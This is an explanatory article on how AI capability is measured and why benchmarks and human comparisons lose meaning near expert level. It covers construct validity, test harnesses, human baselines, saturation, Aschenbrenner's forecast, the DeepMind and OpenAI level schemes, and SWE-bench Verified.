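# How AI capability progress is measured and whether it continues past human expert level

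## What it means to measure an AI system's capability

Measuring the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it tasks, scoring what it produces and drawing conclusions about what it can do. Developers use the results to compare systems and decide what to release, and governments use them when writing rules. AI systems have usually been compared with people, such as schoolchildren, graduates or specialists. This comparison becomes difficult once a system does as well as the specialists who wrote the test, because the people who would have to write harder questions may not know the answers. Whether AI systems keep improving past that point, and how anyone could tell, depends on both the systems and the tests.

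Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text. A program that continues text well enough can also answer questions, translate and write code. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Since late 2024, the leading models have also generated long private reasoning before they reply. An agent is such a model run in a loop. The model outputs a request to run code, search the web or click on a screen, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next step. The loop can run for hours.

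The pace of AI progress in 2026 has made it pressing to ask what measuring capability means. In March, according to the programmer Simon Willison, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can.) Every leading system the foundation tested at launch scored below 1%, the trade magazine R&D World reported. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that its new model had scored 99.9% by September. But in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including that model's successor, on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results conflict less than they seem to, but seeing why requires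 some care about what a score is.

### From task to score to claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, describes every benchmark as a chain of four parts: a phenomenon of interest, a task chosen to stand for it, a metric for scoring the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The paper's example is GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, meaning the model earns a point if its answer is identical to the official one. The claim is usually that the model reasons well or badly.

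Each of these links can fail. The tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have chosen, and makers often choose for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all the tasks came from datasets that were already available. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators, for example, the examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence that a system can do arithmetic with harder numbers.

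Scoring can also make capability harder to measure. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and about a fifth required answers in a particular format. A model that does the mathematics correctly but gets the format wrong scores zero, the same as a model that cannot do the mathematics. A different sample of questions would also have given a slightly different score, but only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results.

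Psychologists, who test people for abilities that can't be observed directly, use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark. An Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results as if they were the model's general abilities. It notes that a score can be distorted, with no change in the model's ability, when test questions have leaked into the training text or the official answers contain mistakes.

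A person's exam results are usually a good enough guide to their broader abilities. For example, an employer can assume that a new hire with a mathematics degree can also read charts and remember what she heard yesterday. These abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a language model.

### The harness

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. For example, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the model's attempts and reports that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves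 and a few brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

They changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the foundation later ran a similar comparison on GPT-6 Astra and found a larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, the model reached 96.7% in the second harness.

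Probably neither of these is the model's real score. ARC Prize now publishes both, on the grounds that the standard harness compares models from different companies under identical minimal conditions, while the other gives an idea of what a model can do with the setup its maker designed for it. Scores from the two harnesses should not be compared with each other. Much of the press did this when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

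### Human baselines and uneven capability

A claim that a model has reached "human level" on a test requires a human baseline, which is the result that a stated group of people obtained on the same tasks under stated conditions. That result depends heavily on both the group and the conditions. Only about a third of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is among the more careful ones. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid 458 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person saw a game once and had one attempt. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs, and the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The foundation previously used the second-best player's number, but changed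 this after noticing that a lucky run could set the baseline. An AI system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline.

The foundation also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. It revised or removed games that proved too hard, but in one of the public games only 2 of 14 attempts succeeded. The foundation's median for each level excludes people who got stuck on it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's own logs that the average human tester would score about 48%. A model that scores 60% is therefore well below human level if "human" means the median among those who succeeded, but comfortably above it if "human" means the average person who sat down to play. The choice to use testers without relevant expertise also affects what "human level" means.

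Even a perfect baseline applies to only one set of tasks. Language models exceed experts on some tasks and fall short of ordinary people on others. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes a test in which staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave several models the instruction manual and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. The staff had no proper human baseline, but their own trials suggested that a person can do the task in well under half an hour. Some models of the time also recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned, which would leave the car behind.

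Some of this unevenness is an artefact of measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol settled an open mathematical problem but failed at simple puzzle games, in good part because the test harness kept wiping its memory. Without that problem, it scored 38.3%, which was still below the average tester's score. Two months later its successor had closed that gap, which is a reason to put a date on any list of things AI cannot do.

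### What arithmetic a score allows

Two pupils sit a mathematics test with ten questions. Ada gets 6 right and Ben gets 4. Ada is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to say that she is 50% better because 6 is 50% more than 4. If the teacher had replaced two questions that both pupils could answer with two that neither could, Ada would have scored 4 and Ben 2. Her score would then be twice his, although neither pupil's ability had changed. The two-mark gap also depends on the choice of questions. If the teacher had instead replaced two questions that only Ada could answer with two that both could, both would have scored 6.

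People who study measurement classify scales by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero degrees Celsius is just the point where water freezes. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length and weight do. The number of correct answers is also a ratio scale, so Ada did answer 50% more questions correctly than Ben, but it doesn't follow that she knows 50% more mathematics.

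Ranking AI models can't answer many of the questions people have about progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that anyone who calls a new model a big leap, or thinks the field is "hitting the wall", is making a claim about how much capability has changed, and so needs an interval scale of capability. Lewis holds that there isn't one. This seems clearly right for raw benchmark scores. If most of a benchmark's questions fall within a narrow band of difficulty, the scores of a steadily improving series of models will stay low, rise suddenly, and then level off, entirely because of the choice of questions.

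When capability is uneven, even the ranking can change with what is tested. Ben might beat Ada on an exam full of geometry. Lee found a similar pattern among leading AI models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, with OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in programming.

### Why a curve goes flat

If the scores of successive models on a benchmark rise for two years and then level off, AI may have stopped improving. Alternatively, the models may have reached the top of the benchmark's scale, or they may be getting better at things it doesn't test.

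A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer tell the best systems apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The differences between the top models must be too small to separate from statistical noise, and their scores must be close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. In practice, the paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a limited number of questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a good example of saturation. Six recent models all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it in the table that accompanies OpenAI's announcement.

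This definition rightly leaves out human performance, because models that all score above the human baseline can still differ clearly from one another, and a benchmark that measures those differences is still useful. Saturation is not necessarily a problem either, since models may saturate a valid test simply because they have mastered the task.

Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" to describe top models scoring alike but well below the ceiling. Progress may really have halted, or the test may be noisy or insensitive. They note that some earlier benchmarks began to separate models again once developers introduced new methods, such as lengthy reasoning or tool use. Stagnation is harder to tell from saturation than the definitions suggest, because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Their index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a tight cluster of models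 at 40% can register much like one at 95%. A reader therefore also needs to check the scores themselves, and preferably the questions the models got wrong.

The remaining possibility, improvement that the test does not sample, is easy to see if one takes a single pair of models and looks at several tests. These are OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
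|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

GPQA Diamond scores barely changed between the two models, probably because the test leaves little room to improve. LifeSciBench scores were just as flat, at 60%, even though there appears to be room above that. The new model may be no better at that kind of biology, the remaining questions may need a skill that neither model has, or the grading may reject good answers. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone. But the other rows do rule out the broad conclusion that the newer model had not improved.

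Rising benchmark scores can also mislead. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that AI systems keep saturating benchmarks while their economic effect seems to grow more slowly. They attribute this partly to a preference for tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks. Benchmarks that more closely resemble paid work tend to be much further from saturation. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, consists of real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that the best system met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark was released. If scores levelled off there, it would be hard to attribute the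 plateau to saturation, since most of the projects would still be unsolved.

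## School-grade comparisons and numbered levels

Many public claims about AI progress compare a model with a person at some stage of education, without mentioning a benchmark. These comparisons are easy to remember, and they seem to describe the model's overall ability, whereas a benchmark score describes only its performance on one set of tasks.

In a June 2024 interview with Dartmouth's engineering school, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, put GPT-3 at "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler, and expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years, as Larsen (2024) reports in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2025, respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, used a more detailed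 scale in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar comparison, reported in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

| Model | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Murati (2024) | Altman (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | not mentioned | not mentioned |
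| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler | college student |
| Later models | better than PhDs and the best experts, by the end of 2027 | PhD for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in any topic (GPT-5) |

Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler, while Altman compared it to a high school student, although both worked at OpenAI and knew the model. Their comparisons also imply different amounts of improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, equivalent to most of a childhood for Murati and a few years for Altman.

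Altman and Aschenbrenner may have had different things in mind. Altman was describing what a conversation felt like. Aschenbrenner asked which of a model's outputs would have impressed people if a child had produced them. Some of his GPT-2 examples were hand-picked, which is not how preschoolers are graded. One of them, a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, was the best of ten tries. He had stronger evidence for GPT-4, which outscored the vast majority of high school students on their own exams.

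"PhD-level" is the vaguest of these labels. A doctorate shows that someone spent years on original research in one narrow field, so no person fits Elon Musk's July 2025 description of his company's chatbot Grok as "better than PhD level in everything". The label might mean that a model can answer the questions a PhD holder can answer, which is roughly what the test scores behind the label measure, or that it can do a PhD holder's job. Murati was more careful, saying "for specific tasks" and adding that in many tasks the systems were not at human level. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told the BBC that the GPT-5 launch might be "mostly marketing". Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense", according to Tangermann in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*.

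### Aschenbrenner's projection

Aschenbrenner used his ladder to make a forecast. He starts with the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Using estimates from Epoch AI, he puts GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ operations, GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He calculates that training computation grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

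Developers also found better algorithms during those years. A method that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation has the same effect as ten times as much hardware. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by these algorithmic gains. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms contributed another one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, for a total growth in effective compute of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. The models went from preschooler to smart high-schooler on his ladder in the same period.

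He then projects both kinds of growth forward to the end of 2027:

| Growth in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a developer with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute. Since the projected gain in effective compute is about as large as the previous one, Aschenbrenner expects another capability jump of the same size, which would take models from the level of a smart high-schooler to outperforming PhDs and the best experts in a field.

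His best guess of five orders of magnitude looks a little high by his own numbers. He assumes that hardware and algorithms will each add about half an order of magnitude a year, which makes four in four years. Reaching five requires either unusually fast algorithmic progress or the larger of the two computing clusters he considers. He calls the larger cluster plausible and the smaller one "very likely". Four orders of magnitude would still be an enormous increase, but smaller than the one it is supposed to repeat.

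Aschenbrenner describes one more source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, which he admits is hard to put on the same scale. A model that must answer a hard math problem instantly will do worse than one that can reason step by step, and a model without tools or a long memory can't do most office work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that GPT-4 scored 5% on a set of agent tasks in its raw form, 20% with the extra training it had received by its release, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and better software around it. Aschenbrenner expected such changes to turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers by 2027.

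### Whether equal compute buys equal rungs

The forecast holds only if multiplying effective compute by the same factor always moves a model up the ladder by the same amount. Aschenbrenner has good evidence for a weaker claim, that we should expect more compute to keep improving models. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, and he cites a consistent trend over more than 15 orders of magnitude. Success on coding problems also rose predictably over six orders of magnitude. But neither trend measures the distance from a high school student to a PhD.

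His figures for the earlier models are also inconclusive. He treats GPT-3 as mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, so going from preschooler to elementary schooler took about two orders of magnitude. Going from there to smart high-schooler took 2.5 to 4, with 1.5 to 2 from hardware and one to two from algorithms. The second jump may have been larger, or jumps of the same size may require more scaling at higher levels. With only three models and no agreed spacing between the grades, the data fit both a straight line and a curve that flattens just above the high-schooler level.

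The second half of the ladder also differs in kind from the first. Nearly every preschooler becomes a teenager by getting older, but only a small minority of teenagers ever earn a doctorate, and those who do have specialized. Aschenbrenner says that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child. Taken literally, this would make the 2027 model about thirty years old, and the gap between a seventeen-year-old and a thirty-year-old is much smaller than the gap between a preschooler and a seventeen-year-old.

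Testing the premise would require an interval scale of ability that was fixed without looking at compute. One would then estimate effective compute for a long series of models, keep the tools and software around them the same, and check whether a line through the early models predicts the later ones. This is difficult, partly because the leading companies no longer publish their algorithmic gains. Outsiders usually estimate those gains by measuring how much less compute a new method needs to reach a given level of performance. If they use the same performance measure to test the premise, the method guarantees that the new models will fall on the old line.

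Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected the day after the essay came out. In *AGI by 2027?* (Marcus, 2024), he wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high-schooler, some worse and "very few reliably". He wouldn't hire it, even with a robot body, for common teenage jobs such as lifeguarding or working in a grocery store. He added that smart high-schoolers often do original work, such as science fair projects, and that GPT-4 had done none on its own as far as he knew. He also complained that Aschenbrenner's graph, which has effective compute on one vertical axis and school grades on the other, presupposes its conclusion. That seems right, but he goes too far in calling every data point "imaginary", because the compute figures are real estimates and only the grades are made up.

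Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this. He calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but thinks it is informative. He grants that GPT-4 is uneven, but he thinks most of its failures come from handicaps that developers can remove, and that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there". The METR results partly support him, as does the later GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on puzzle games nearly tripled once OpenAI stopped the test software from wiping its memory. But nobody can tell in advance which failures are removable handicaps and which are missing abilities. If every failure counts as a handicap until someone fixes it, "smart high-schooler" describes a model that doesn't exist yet, and no test result could show that the grade was wrong.

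### The 2027 forecast in late 2026

With a year to go, Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up far better than Marcus's response suggested it would. Stephen Witt wrote in *The New Yorker* in November 2026 that the prediction that AI would outperform "even Ph.D.s at intellectual tasks" had come true (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). This is fair for many well-defined problems, and Marcus's point about original work no longer holds, because models have now settled open questions in mathematics. Aschenbrenner had also listed computer use among the abilities that models lacked, and OpenAI made it a headline feature of GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

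His own definition of AGI was a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is more demanding than doing well on intellectual tasks. The best public evidence on this comes from the AI company Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models now get better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative.

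METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's scheme, because better algorithms also raise effective compute. But the premise is hard to refute, because one can count almost any unexpected gain as algorithmic progress.

Another METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared how much two Anthropic models help people with research. Participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to a later one, but it comes from a small pilot on a single task, and people in both groups were working alongside the AI. Epoch AI's tests in November, in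 which no model met the standard for an employee, also suggest that AI is a very good assistant to AI researchers but can't yet replace them.

The replacement may still arrive in 2027. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Aschenbrenner now expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), although he runs a hedge fund that profits if investors come to agree with him.

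If Aschenbrenner turns out to be right, the school-grade comparisons will account for only part of his success. Todd lists longer reasoning and better agent software, alongside larger training runs, among the drivers of progress that kept working. Aschenbrenner predicted the first two, but as forms of unhobbling, which his graph of effective compute leaves out.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

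Numbered levels are meant to replace impressions with stated criteria. The best-known scheme, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates systems on performance and generality. A Level 1 ("emerging") system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Systems at Levels 2 to 4 ("competent", "expert" and "virtuoso") reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively. A Level 5 ("superhuman") system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

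Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a small set of them, and a general version, for most non-physical tasks, so a system can rate higher on some tasks than it does overall. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as superhuman but narrow. They put the September 2023 version of ChatGPT at Level 1 for general ability, although it was already competent at short essays and simple programming.

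The percentiles are less precise than they look because they depend on the comparison group, which even "Levels of AGI", the paper that proposed the scheme, applies inconsistently. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as an expert system because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Under the paper's own rule, an expert system should be better than 90% of people who can draw, which is a much harder test.

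The scheme is least finished in its treatment of generality. A general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory and what share a system must pass. They think the share would be very high but probably below 100%, and they propose no benchmark. These gaps matter a great deal for uneven systems. Suppose a model matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and the 20th on the rest. It is a virtuoso if "most" means a bare majority, but not even competent if "most" means 90%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead bases its levels on a system's worst result in each family of tests, so one serious weakness is enough to keep a system's level low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, and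 *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their criticism that the DeepMind scheme offers only "narrow" and "general".

The top level, artificial superintelligence, requires a system to outperform 100% of humans at a wide range of tasks. For a single game, testers can check this by having the system play the champions. For cognitive work in general, they would need the best person in the world at each task, and a sample of volunteers is unlikely to include them. Morris and colleagues also imagine abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Testers couldn't use a human baseline for those and would need another way to check the answers. And because a percentile can't go above 100, a system that narrowly beats the best human gets the same rating as one that is far better.

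*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), makes the lower levels easier to test. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions and reporting the percentage of people that a system beats on each faculty. The highest profile they describe is the 99th percentile on all ten. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but a single unusual volunteer can change the maximum, which makes its uncertainty hard to quantify.

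Burnell and colleagues also use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. This is sensible for faculties such as attention, which no profession specializes in. But a 99th-percentile score here is weaker evidence of ability at specialist work than a "virtuoso" rating in the 2023 scheme. They also report that good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning and attention, so the framework can't yet be used to rate the models of late 2026.

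*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the 2023 levels with separating breadth from performance, but points out that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. This leaves a lot of discretion with Google DeepMind, whose own models are among those to be rated.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a different ladder in July 2024. The wording, which Bloomberg obtained and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reproduces, is short:

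- Level 1, Chatbots: AI with conversational language
- Level 2, Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
- Level 3, Agents: systems that can take actions
- Level 4, Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
- Level 5, Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes Level 2 as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. PYMNTS describes agents that can spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI called the levels a work in progress, in a post that the 311 Institute quotes.

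School-grade comparisons end at the doctorate, which is the second of OpenAI's five levels. The higher levels describe the kind of work a system does rather than how clever it is. The levels therefore don't all measure the same thing, and a system needn't reach them in order. A model can contribute to an invention in mathematics, which would seem to satisfy Level 4, and still be unable to manage someone's affairs for several days, which belongs to a lower level. The wording is also loose enough to make the lower levels easy to claim, since even a program that books the wrong flight has taken an action.

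Level 5 would be hard to check. Organizations range from village bakeries to national tax offices, and someone would have to choose one, decide how much human help to allow, let the AI run it for months or years, and compare the results with those of a similar organization run by people. Luck and market conditions would still affect the outcome. OpenAI published no such procedure. Goldman also noticed that the term AGI isn't on the list, although building AGI is the company's stated purpose, so reaching any particular level wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had succeeded.

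### After the PhD

School grades work as a scale because children follow roughly the same curriculum and take exams set by teachers who know more than they do. Neither condition holds after the doctorate. Researchers specialize, nobody knows the answers to the questions they work on, and there are no further exams. People distinguish a new PhD from a Nobel laureate by their achievements, which depend on opportunity, luck and time as well as ability. Altman called GPT-5 a PhD-level expert in any topic, which left no higher grade for its successor.

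OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, leads with benchmark scores, but at the press briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that when people look back on its arrival "it might be about this model", but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini reports that Brockman thought AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment, as he had once predicted it would.

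A claim that we have entered an "AGI era" is even harder to check than a school-grade comparison. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which one could at least try to test. Brockman instead called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* notes that Altman had dismissed AGI earlier in the year as "not a super useful term" and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

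Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is more useful than a school grade. Cotra (2026) explains this threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic already has.

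This kind of measure can continue past the level of a human expert, since research can always go faster. But "twice as fast" is well defined only if capability is measured on an interval scale. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate is a factor of about two, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

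## Fixed tests and why their scores run out near expert level

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rests partly on benchmark scores, and most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%. In practice, scores stop being informative somewhat below that, usually at about the point where models become as reliable as the people who wrote the answers.

### What mistakes in the answer key do

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the official answers to 20 of them (4%) are wrong. A model that never makes a mistake loses those 20 marks and scores 96%. It could score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Models that do make mistakes score lower, but the gaps between the good ones shrink:

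| Questions the model really gets wrong | Measured score | Share of lost marks caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.8% | 17% |
| 4% | 92.2% | 51% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 81% |
| 0% | 96.0% | 100% |

A model that gets 1% of questions wrong makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that gets 4% wrong, which matters a lot to anyone who has to check its work. But their test scores differ by less than three percentage points, and about four fifths of the marks the better model loses are caused by errors in the test itself.

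Chance also makes the scores less precise, because the 500 questions are only a sample of those the examiners might have asked. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. For a score of 95% on 500 questions, it is just under one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 points, so the scores must differ by more than roughly 2.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A flawless model would score only 1.9 points higher than one that errs on 2% of questions.

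Comparing the two models question by question would help, because both took the same test and lost marks on the same 20 bad questions. But a leaderboard that gives only total scores doesn't allow this, and even with the full results, only about ten questions would separate the models.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues used similar reasoning to build an index of saturation. They divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark by the gap's standard error to get R. The index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the two scores tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

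They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones on which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported their models' results between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

These numbers depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that the size of a test doesn't dominate the index. A test with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. If the top five models on that test score between 94% and 96%, the index is 0.91, which is very high. If all 500 questions were counted, it would be 0.12, which they would call low. Nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated by this measure, but counting every question could give a much smaller share from the same leaderboards.

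The study also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which correlate with saturation. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference isn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error.

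Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert design delays saturation, though they can't fully separate its effect from that of age, because the crowdsourced tests are mostly older. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the result makes sense if scores rise mostly because models get better or because developers train them on similar questions, since secrecy prevents neither.

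### SWE-bench Verified, from writing to retirement

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from August 2024 until early 2026. Its makers were careful, but it still had most of the problems a test can have.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source software projects. For each task, a user had reported a bug in a public post. A programmer later submitted a fix, along with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The model is given the post and the old code, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if every test passes.

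The tests therefore serve as the answer key, although the programmers wrote them only to check their own fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. These became SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

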